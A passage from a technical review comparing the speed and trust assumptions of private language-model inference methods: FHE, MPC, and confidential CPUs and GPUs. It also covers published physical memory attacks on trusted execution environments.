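The NEXUS time is an estimate because one of BERT-Base's matrix products did not fit into the GPU's memory. Huang and colleagues timed a smaller product and scaled up in proportion to the amount of computation. Their FHE time of 164 seconds for the image network ResNet-50 is also an estimate. They measured two smaller networks directly, at 4.0 seconds for BERT-Tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, and 1.7 seconds for ResNet-20. The MPC times are partly calculated, because both parties ran on one machine and the researchers worked out the network time from the number and size of the messages.

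On a local network, both MPC systems are much faster than FHE. Over a long distance, CrypTen is slower than FHE, even with a very fast connection. SIGMA is still faster than FHE unless the connection is slow and the total includes SIGMA's keys.

However, local networks are probably the less realistic case. MPC requires parties that do not collude, and a user has little reason to believe that two servers in the same building meet this requirement, especially if one company controls both. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the long-distance results as the main ones.

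### Network delay slows MPC

In the rows with 50 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, only the round-trip time changes, from 0.02 to 70 milliseconds. This adds about 177 seconds to CrypTen's online time, or roughly 2,500 sequential round trips at 70 milliseconds each. It adds 32 seconds to SIGMA's, or about 450 round trips. Each party must wait for the other's message before starting the next step of a comparison or multiplication, so neither extra bandwidth nor faster processors help much.

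The number of round trips depends mainly on the depth of the network. BERT-Base has six times as many layers as BERT-Tiny. With a latency of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte a second, CrypTen's online time also rises about sixfold, from 32 to 186 seconds. FHE's time rises 37-fold, from 4 seconds to an estimated 149, because BERT-Base requires about 55 times as much arithmetic.

Processing many inputs together reduces the delay per input, because one message can carry values for all of them. Over the fastest long-distance link, CrypTen completes 51 times as many BERT-Base passes per second with 128 inputs at a time as it does with one. This works well for a company classifying many documents, but it is less useful for someone waiting for one answer, since each batch takes more than seven minutes.

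### Computation and memory slow FHE

An FHE client sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted result, so the distance between client and server barely affects speed. The server's computation is slow because every multiplication operates on ciphertexts that can be thousands of times as large as the numbers they hide, and bootstrapping adds more work. The server also needs several gigabytes of special keys to shift slots, multiply ciphertexts and bootstrap.

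BERT-Tiny's 4.4 million parameters would take up less than 20 megabytes in plaintext at four bytes each, but the model used 18.6 gigabytes of GPU memory under FHE. Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest layer of BERT-Base would need 112 gigabytes under FHE, while CrypTen ran the whole model in 4 gigabytes. A server can move ciphertexts to ordinary memory when the GPU is full, but Huang and colleagues estimate that the transfers for that layer could slow BERT-Base down by a factor of 30. Themis fits a much larger model into 59 gigabytes, so careful software can reduce memory use considerably.

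Longer inputs require more computation and memory. In tests with up to 512 tokens, FHE's running time grew faster than either MPC system's when all three skipped the search for the largest attention score before softmax. Including that search adds rounds of communication to MPC, and CrypTen's time then grows faster than SIGMA's.

FHE is not necessarily expensive, though. At the rate Huang and colleagues use, about a tenth of a cent per second, 149 seconds of GPU time costs 15 cents. The cost of MPC depends mostly on how much data is sent between the parties, so SIGMA's key transfers can cost more than the computation. But FHE used the most energy in nearly all of Huang and colleagues' settings.

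### Almost no published results are comparable

Such controlled tests are rare. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026 to see whether the published results of each of the 1,891 possible pairs could be compared fairly. They checked eight conditions, including the type of model, what the system hides, which parties must be trusted, whether the model is altered, which phases the reported time covers, and what network is assumed.

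In 395 pairs of systems, both run the same type of workload, and in 277 of these they also preserve the model to the same degree. Only 58 of those pairs also match in their trust assumptions, what they hide, and what their measurements include. A single pair, NEXUS and Euston, meets the remaining conditions, because Euston deliberately reimplemented NEXUS. Even these two papers disagree about whether the total time should include the user's own preparation.

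Researchers often compare BumbleBee and BOLT, which match on six conditions, but both papers lack information needed for a valid comparison. BOLT does not state whether its time is an average over several inputs, and BumbleBee reports the number of communication rounds only for individual components.

The count of one comparable pair depends on how the auditors classified each paper. As a check, they had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, extract the same details independently. It agreed with them about the adversary in 87% of papers, but about the number and role of the parties in only 63%. The auditors settled disagreements by rereading the papers, but a different auditor might still classify some systems differently. The finding that few pairs are comparable is more robust. Even if every missing detail counted as a match, only 93 pairs, or about 5%, would be comparable.

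The audit also covers the speed-ups that each team reports over earlier work. Better cryptography contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside some other change, such as a simpler model, newer hardware, larger batches or a different way of measuring performance. A reported tenfold speed-up therefore does not mean that the cryptography is ten times as fast.

Model size has increased more slowly than speed. The largest dense model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when SIGMA set the record that still stands. Counting this as the record is generous, because SIGMA depends on a dealer and its timing excludes the offline phase. CryptoMoE runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but the model is not dense, because it uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE reaches 70 billion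 but encrypts only part of the transformer. The largest public models have more than a trillion parameters.

### Projections for larger models

Nobody has run a fully protected 70-billion-parameter model, so Das and colleagues estimated the time from smaller ones:

| System | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online only | About 2 min per token | About 6 min |
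| NEXUS, share of a 32-query batch | About 8 min | About 44 min |
| PUMA | About 27 min | About 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | About 2.3 h | About 13 h |
| NEXUS, one query | About 4 h | About 23 h |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model would take 16 hours with SIGMA, without counting its keys, and 83 days with NEXUS on a single query. An unprotected model of this size needs tens of milliseconds per token.

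The projections assume that cost grows as a power of the number of parameters P:

cost ∝ P^β

If β = 1, doubling the model's size doubles the inference time. The SIGMA paper reports results for several model sizes, from 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues could fit β to the data. To test the method, they fitted β without the largest model and predicted that model's time to within 7.7%.

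For PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS, they had only one large model each, so they had to choose β themselves. They set it to 1, which means that computing time grows in proportion to P. BumbleBee takes 832 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a model ten times as large would take 8,320 seconds, or 2.3 hours. They assumed that its communication grows with the square root of P, from 5.6 gigabytes to about 18, because a matrix with four times as many weights has only twice as many outputs. Varying β from 0.8 to 1.2 gave BumbleBee times per token from about an hour and a half to just under four hours.

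The projections could be too low. Larger models may hit limits that smaller ones don't, for example by running out of GPU memory or needing larger encryption settings or more frequent bootstrapping. A curve fitted to small models cannot predict the resulting jumps in time, and 70 billion parameters is more than five times the largest size anyone has measured. SIGMA's projection may also be too low because its measured time rose from 23 to 38 seconds between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is steeper than the fitted curve. If growth continued at that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 150 seconds per token instead of 115.

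These figures could also be too high, since they describe older systems on the hardware of the time. Themis processes a prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one GPU, whereas NEXUS needs about 28 minutes on four for a single query. The same simple scaling to 70 billion parameters gives about 53 minutes for Themis and four hours for NEXUS. The hardware and timing rules differ, and Themis would need more memory than one H100 has, so the comparison only roughly suggests that newer software is several times faster.

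Das and colleagues put the overall slowdown relative to plaintext inference at three to five orders of magnitude. In their survey of CKKS systems, Al Badawi and colleagues estimate roughly four, which matches EncFormer's factor of 28,000, and they consider this slowdown the main barrier to practical use. The 20 systems they reviewed disprove the conclusion of earlier surveys that FHE could not feasibly handle the non-linear functions of modern networks. But Al Badawi and colleagues still find encrypted inference too slow for many interactive applications.

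Communication also limits speed. At 70 billion parameters, the three MPC-based systems would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, that would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors are.

### The case for much faster encryption

Optimists can point to the rapid fall in inference times. With faithful approximations of the non-linear functions, THOR needed 602 seconds for BERT-Base on a GPU in its developers' own test. Lim and colleagues report 100.55 seconds for Tricycle, a newer system that processes several attention heads in the same ciphertext. Themis's 4.5-fold speedup is stronger evidence because the two versions compared ran the same model with the same encryption settings on the same GPU, and differed only in how the data and code were arranged.

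Better libraries also help. Zhu and colleagues timed the basic CKKS operations in two GPU libraries with identical settings. Shifting the slots of a ciphertext took 33 milliseconds in one and 2.3 in the other. The faster library does not support bootstrapping, so a system that relies on FHE alone cannot yet use it for a deep network.

Another option is to use more GPUs, and *TurboFHE* (2026) is one of several frameworks for spreading encrypted language models across many of them. Adding GPUs brings diminishing returns, however. The Mamba-2 model ran only 2.1 times as fast on four GPUs as on one.

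The long-term argument for FHE is that processors improve faster than networks. A signal cannot cross an ocean faster than light, so MPC's round trips will remain slow, while FHE benefits from every improvement in computing. Huang and colleagues modelled a future in which computing speed has improved 100 times as much as communication. FHE then overtakes SIGMA if the comparison includes SIGMA's offline phase, but it still has difficulty matching the online phase alone.

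Dedicated chips could bring that future closer. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a processor built for FHE. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, it performs FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel Xeon. The chip is the result of a five-year programme, as reported in The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use?*

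The factor of 5,000 is relative to an ordinary processor. The fastest encrypted transformers already run on GPUs, so the chip would probably narrow their gap to plaintext by less than that. The figures are also for individual mathematical operations. A full language model has to move huge ciphertexts in and out of memory, which may limit the gain. In one demonstration, Intel used the chip to check a digitally cast vote, a much smaller task than running a transformer. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a proof of concept and not yet a useful accelerator.

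If a future chip ran Themis 100 times as fast as an H100 does, which is a generous assumption, the first token from Llama 3 8B would arrive in under four seconds. Without an encrypted cache, a 500-token answer would still take half an hour. With the same speedup, Tricycle's pass through BERT-Base would take about one second, fast enough to classify a confidential document while the user waits.

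## How fast inference with trusted hardware is

Trusted hardware runs the model on plaintext, so it avoids the huge ciphertexts and repeated network round trips that slow down cryptographic inference. Enclaves were slow in 2018, when Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom, because they had little memory and their protection did not extend to GPUs. Confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs have since removed both limits. A well-configured server now loses a few percent of its speed, although unsuitable software can still reduce its speed by a third or more.

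### Slalom's experiments

Tramèr and Boneh ran the SGX enclave on a single thread of a desktop Intel processor and used an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. At the time, SGX offered at most 128 megabytes of protected memory. VGG16 takes up about 500 megabytes, so an enclave running the whole network had to keep moving encrypted data in and out of ordinary memory.

With masks and checks, inference was 10.7 times as fast as in the enclave alone for VGG16, and 4.1 times as fast for a modified MobileNet. The modification removed the activation functions between certain pairs of convolutions, so the enclave could treat each pair as one linear layer. Checks without masks were faster still, with speed-ups of up to 20.3 times for VGG16 and 6.4 times for the modified MobileNet, because masking makes the enclave read and write more memory.

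Tramèr and Boneh also report speed-ups of 4.4 to 9.0 times for private, verified inference on several ResNets. The code for these tests performed all the necessary operations, so the times are informative, but it used placeholder correction terms and so was not a working private system. None of the private results count the offline phase. Some of the gain on VGG16 came from the memory limit. On the same processor outside SGX, the private version was 8.1 times as fast as direct computation.

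The paper compares several approaches by their throughput relative to an enclave that runs the whole network. One of these approaches, SafetyNets, uses cryptography to prove that an answer is correct but does not hide the input.

| Approach | Relative throughput |
|---|---|
| Gazelle | At most 1/1,000 |
| SafetyNets | At most 1/200 |
| Whole network in the enclave | 1 |
| Slalom, online phase | 4 to 20 |
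| Unprotected GPU | At least 50 |

The comparison with Gazelle uses an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. The enclave classified 450 images a second, while Gazelle took 3.5 seconds for one image, so the enclave was about 1,600 times as fast. The hardware was not identical, but that could hardly explain the gap. Slalom was still much slower than an unprotected GPU because the enclave's work on masks, checks and non-linear steps took at least 90% of the running time.

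### Whole language models inside a CPU

Confidential virtual machines removed the memory limit. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters entirely inside CPU TEEs. The tests used SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, on server processors with built-in circuits for matrix multiplication.

On one processor, with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, SGX slowed Llama 2 7B by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX slowed it by 5.5% to 10.7%. Each token took less than 200 milliseconds, the standard Chrapek and colleagues use because people take about that long to read a word. Part of TDX's overhead comes from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine was 1.8% to 5.4% slower than the bare server.

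The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit into the memory attached to one processor. The hardware has to encrypt all data that moves between processors, and the settings that should have kept data close to the processor using it had no effect under TDX. In the two-processor tests, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%. The largest model also missed the 200-millisecond target.

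CPUs can still be cheaper for small jobs. At Google's spot prices, generating text with Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential GPU as on a CPU with TDX. The CPU's cost advantage shrank quickly with longer inputs and disappeared when 128 requests were processed together (a batch size of 128).

### The path of a prompt into a confidential GPU

A confidential GPU works together with a CPU TEE, usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs the serving software. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype chat service with an AMD confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU with a TEE of its own. In such a system, a prompt takes the following path:

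1. The user's laptop and the virtual machine agree on a fresh encryption key, and the laptop checks attestations from both the CPU and the GPU.
2. The laptop encrypts the prompt and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts it in protected memory and splits it into tokens.
3. The GPU cannot read this protected memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the tokens again and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them.
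4. The GPU runs the model on plaintext.
5. The GPU returns each new token through a bounce buffer, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer for the laptop.

The weights also pass through bounce buffers, but only when the server loads the model. After that, they stay in the GPU's memory along with the KV cache.

Attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat in the prototype. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.2 seconds with the verifier on the same machine. Encrypting and decrypting the messages added only milliseconds.

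The fourth step runs at nearly full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the B300, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. In confidential mode, matrix products ran at 99.8% of their normal speed and a memory test at 91%. They explain that the GPU protects its memory with access controls instead of encrypting every byte. The overhead therefore arises mainly where data and commands enter or leave the GPU.

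### Kernel launches and blocked copies

A CPU directs a GPU by launching kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix product. In confidential mode, the CPU has to send each launch command over an encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a launch on the same server took 15.7 microseconds with confidential mode on and 3.45 microseconds with it off.

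The extra 12 microseconds per launch add up because generating a token can take nearly 200 launches. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode increased the time for one step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the operations in advance as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single command, confidential mode increased the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

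Real serving software often falls between these two cases. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, splits the graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. With eight requests at a time, Qwen3.5-9B generated 1,772 tokens a second without protection and 1,179 with it. Protection reduced throughput by 33% and added 2.3 milliseconds to each step, almost exactly what 185 slower launches would add.

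The second source of overhead is copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program until it finishes, so the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid found that Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on one B200 with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. They moved the copying to a separate worker thread and made other changes for confidential mode. With these patches, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% with 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The largest loss for other prompt and answer lengths was 6.5%.

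Yin and Wang found the same problem with vLLM on the B300, where serving throughput fell by 13% to 27%. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in their main test, and using a worker thread recovered up to 92% under heavy load. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the effects are large, and two teams using different software traced them to the same cause.

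Faster GPUs make these delays more noticeable. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, but the delay for each encrypted transfer stays roughly the same.

Loading a model can also be slow because a program normally gets only about a fifth of the usual transfer speed. The 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on the B300. A loader that used several secure channels in parallel took 8.4 seconds.

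### Encrypted links between GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. The H100 does not encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA's earlier solution, Protected PCIe, assigned a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests this encryption reduced the speed of common multi-GPU operations by about 10%.

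The slowdown depends on how often a model's GPUs exchange data. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix, and the GPUs have to add up their partial results in every layer. Asad and Grunseid tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, it lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s. On four, it lost 1.5% and produced 94% as many tokens as on eight.

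Relative overhead is higher for short answers. When the model generated only 256 tokens per request on eight GPUs, the loss was 14%. Most of the delay occurs while the GPUs process the prompt and exchange large amounts of encrypted data, and a short answer spreads that delay over fewer tokens. With 32,768 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, the loss was too small to measure.

The eight protected GPUs generated about 2,450 tokens a second for 32 users, or about 77 per user. At that rate, a user would wait less than seven seconds for a 500-token answer. With a 70-billion-parameter model, SIGMA would take a projected 16 hours to produce an answer of that length, not counting the time for its keys.

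These results are all for a single server. Confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data for another server has to pass through the CPU and its encrypted buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. This is a problem for services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, because they have to transfer the KV cache between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a setup, but they expect TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices directly to a confidential virtual machine, to allow direct transfers once hardware and drivers support it.

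### Why the reported overheads differ

Published overheads for confidential GPUs range from almost nothing to more than half. Biderman and colleagues found that confidential mode added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Schambach and colleagues measured throughput overheads of 35% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. NVIDIA published its own results for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026).

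| Test | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens in / out | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One CPU with TDX | Llama 2 7B | 1 or 6 | 1,024 / 128 | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Varied | Varied | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3B model | 1–128, averaged | 256 / 48 | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32B model | 1–128, averaged | 256 / 48 | 0.3% |
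| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–64 | 128 / 128 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |

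Model size explains part of the range. A large model spends more time computing at each step, so the fixed delays take up a smaller share of the total. Longer prompts reduce the relative overhead for the same reason. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, the overhead on time to first token fell from 38% with 32 input tokens to 11% with 1,024.

Software probably explains much of the rest, since Chrapek and colleagues found far lower overheads than Schambach and colleagues with a model of similar size. Larger batches reduced the overhead in both studies, but Biderman and colleagues found that it rose sharply from 32 requests upwards. Blocked copies are one possible reason, because they also caused somewhat larger losses under heavier load in Asad and Grunseid's unpatched tests.

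NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level. The largest loss was 7.5%, for a model with nearly 400 billion parameters. Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, also supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unprotected models but gives no measurements.

### When splitting the work still makes sense

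An operator with a confidential GPU has little reason to use Slalom's method for speed. In the 70-billion-parameter transformer used earlier to estimate storage, the enclave and the GPU would have to exchange masked vectors four times per layer: for Q, K and V together, for the result of attention, for the two expanding matrices together, and for the shrinking matrix. That makes 320 exchanges per token, and each has to wait for the one before. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* that applying older splitting methods directly to transformers causes heavy computation in the TEE and heavy traffic to the GPU.

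Splitting is still useful when the available GPU has no TEE. NVIDIA's A100 and older models lack one, and many remain in use. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies splitting to training. A CPU TEE holds the model and the secret random values, while an older GPU computes how the weights should change. The TEE then repeats randomly chosen parts of the GPU's work to check it.

Another use is to verify answers when the input is not secret, because Slalom's checks, unlike its masks, remain worthwhile under constant load. VeriAttn, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, extends this kind of verification to attention and reduces the traffic it requires.

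Splitting can also protect a company's weights on a customer's device, which may have a small TEE but no confidential GPU. Early designs kept only the most sensitive layers in the TEE. Saini and colleagues consider this flawed because it leaves part of the model unprotected and uses the GPU poorly. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a newer split for Llama 2, with the sensitive parts in an enclave and matrix products on the GPU. The split model ran up to 4.7 times as fast as the whole model in a TEE.

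Other systems disguise the weights before giving them to the GPU. Wang, Guan and colleagues find in *SLIM* that the schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure. The attack on precomputed masks described earlier supports the second finding.

### Bifrost: an encrypted GPU beside a trusted CPU

A user may also trust the CPU's manufacturer but not the GPU or its driver. *Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by combining a CPU TEE with fully homomorphic encryption. Only the TEE receives the user's secrets. It encrypts the inputs of the linear layers with CKKS and sends the ciphertexts to the GPU, which cannot decrypt them but can multiply them by the weight matrices.

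The TEE decrypts the results, computes the non-linear functions on plaintext and encrypts the values again for the next linear layer. It also manages the KV cache. The TEE does what the client does in Gazelle, but it is in the same server as the GPU, so the user does not have to stay involved. Re-encrypting the values gives the GPU fresh ciphertexts, so bootstrapping is not needed. Unlike Slalom, Bifrost needs no correction term for each input, but its GPU has to compute on ciphertexts, which is much slower.

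A second version, Bifrost+, processes the whole prompt inside the TEE and uses the encrypted GPU only when generating the answer. The published results for the two versions are of different kinds:

| Version | Model | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifrost+ | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | First token 14.6 to 45.8 times as fast | Measured with CKKS |
| Bifrost+ | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | First token 15.3 to 53.4 times as fast | Measured with CKKS |
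| Bifrost | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 60 seconds, 9.25 times as fast | Estimated |
| Bifrost | Llama 3, 8 billion | 283 seconds, 9.91 times as fast | Estimated |

The speed-ups were measured on small models and only for the first token. Bifrost+ processes the prompt in plaintext inside the TEE, so the speed-ups mainly reflect how much encrypted work it avoids and don't show much about how quickly it generates the rest of the answer. The estimates follow the method used for Euston, an earlier encrypted system. The estimate for Llama 3 8B is not far below the 366 seconds that Themis took in an actual run with homomorphic encryption alone.

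Bifrost's CPU TEE already holds the prompt in plaintext, so it could run the linear layers itself. Chrapek and colleagues showed that a CPU TEE can run a 7-billion-parameter model at less than 200 milliseconds per token. For models of that size, sending encrypted work to a GPU is worthwhile only if it takes less time than running the linear layers in the TEE, and Bifrost's published speed-ups don't include that comparison.

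## What trusted hardware asks the user to trust

A confidential GPU computes on plaintext, so the prompt stays secret only as long as the hardware prevents others from reading it. A remote user has to rely on attestation for evidence that it does.

### The chain behind one attestation

Suppose the doctor's language model runs in a confidential virtual machine that uses Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA GPU attached. Before sending the patient's notes, the laptop asks for a signed statement about the virtual machine, which Intel calls a quote. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how the signature on it leads back to Intel:

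1. Intel's certification service issues a certificate for a key that belongs to one particular processor. The key depends on the chip and on its firmware version.
2. On the server, a small enclave written by Intel holds this key.
3. A second Intel enclave creates another key for signing quotes, and the first enclave vouches for it.
4. The second enclave signs the quote. It contains fingerprints of the virtual machine's software, the firmware version and 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in itself.

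The laptop can send a random number that must reappear in those 64 bytes, so nobody can pass off an old quote as a new one. The GPU produces its own report. Asad and Grunseid explain that the verifier checks this report together with the CPU's quote, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds.

The user has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys secret and to design the chip and firmware soundly. Anyone who obtained Intel's certification keys could certify a machine that has no protection. The chip's design is largely secret. On AMD servers, a security processor inside the main chip signs attestations with a key derived from a secret seed. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD publishes nothing about how it protects this seed. The manufacturer also supplies the firmware, but updates can at least correct flaws in it.

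A fingerprint of the measured software helps only if somebody can inspect the source code and build the same program from it. That was impossible for one component of Microsoft's Azure cloud, a layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, until Microsoft replaced it with an open-source version. The user's chat program usually checks the fingerprint, so the user also trusts whoever wrote that program.

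Even a genuine quote can mislead the client if it comes from a different machine than the one that decrypts the message. An attacker's server could accept the doctor's connection, present the quote of a real confidential virtual machine, read the notes and pass them on. The doctor would still get the expected summary. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted connection, and none prevented such diversions, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that existing defences may require changes to the service's connection software or another layer of encryption.

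### What Slalom shares with a confidential GPU

Slalom requires the user to trust Intel's keys, the processor, its firmware, the enclave's code, the verifier and the people near the machine. The user does not have to trust Slalom's GPU, because it receives only masked inputs and the enclave checks the products it returns. With a confidential GPU, the user must also trust NVIDIA's keys, chip and firmware, and usually much more measured software, since a confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system. A confidential GPU also hides the weights from the host, which Slalom is not designed to do.

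An attacker who can read Slalom's enclave sees the current input directly and can often recover earlier ones. The host passes every masked vector to the GPU and can log it. In the earlier example, the log would contain x + r = (25, 37). The enclave regenerates its masks from a short seed, so someone who steals the seed months later can recompute r = (20, 30) and subtract it from the logged vector to get x = (5, 7). The enclave can limit the damage by choosing new seeds often and erasing the old ones. An attacker who can read the enclave would also learn the secret vectors for Freivalds' check and could then make the GPU return wrong products that pass the check.

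With a confidential GPU, the host can log the encrypted traffic that passes through the bounce buffers and decrypt it later if it obtains the session keys from the virtual machine's memory.

Slalom originally used Intel's SGX enclaves. Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids server processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A new system like Slalom would probably run its trusted part in a confidential virtual machine.

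### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. A fourth followed in September 2026.

Battering RAM redirects memory accesses, which lets an attacker corrupt protected memory or restore its old contents. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the device at $50. KU Leuven, the university behind the research, says it extracted sensitive information from protected servers and that limited access to the motherboard is enough for the attack. WireTap only observes memory traffic, but its developers used it to extract the key with which an SGX machine signs its attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

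In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign any SGX or TDX attestation on any computer.

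The researchers also showed that protecting Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough. They attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all keep the same master key in their enclaves, and obtained that key from one node without using a stolen attestation key. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) interfered with DDR5 memory instead of just reading it. Their device silently discards some of the processor's writes, so old data stays in place. On TDX, they read another virtual machine's memory in plaintext and then restored its original state, so the victim noticed nothing. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate one. TDX has a stronger, optional memory protection mode that blocks the first attack but not the second.

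| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Sensitive data; ability to corrupt or replay protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | SGX, with DDR4 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |
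| DDRop (2026) | One short visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Plaintext memory and forged fingerprints on TDX |

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.

### Why encrypted memory gave away its contents

All these processors encrypt their memory, so an interposer sees only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice under the same key produces the same ciphertext both times. The same value produces different ciphertexts at different addresses because the encryption mixes in the address.

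Suppose a program stores a series of yes-or-no answers at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts A, B, A. The observer can tell that the first and third answers are the same and, if they also know that the first was yes, can work out all three. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary that translates ciphertexts into plaintexts, which works when the data can take only a few values.

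To save time, signing programs compute a table of intermediate results and then look up entries according to the digits of a secret number. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts to tell which entry the program had looked up each time, and so reconstructed the number and the signing key. The program they attacked on the AMD machine takes the same time whatever its secrets are. This is the usual defence against side channels, but it did not stop the attack because the attack did not rely on timing.

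Server processors also cannot check freshness, meaning whether a ciphertext is the latest one written to an address, so an old ciphertext decrypts normally. Battering RAM and DDRop both exploit this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail, but randomised encryption alone would not stop DDRop. The processor would also have to track which version is current.

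Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write, and it also protected against replay. Intel gave up both protections when it raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte for servers. Language models need the larger limit, since a model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a real fix requires new chips.

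### From a stolen CPU key to a fake GPU

None of the four attacks reads the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, but TEE.fail still undermined the GPU's attestation because the GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine to connect it to the user. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, while the CPU's quote is supposed to show that trustworthy software is using it.

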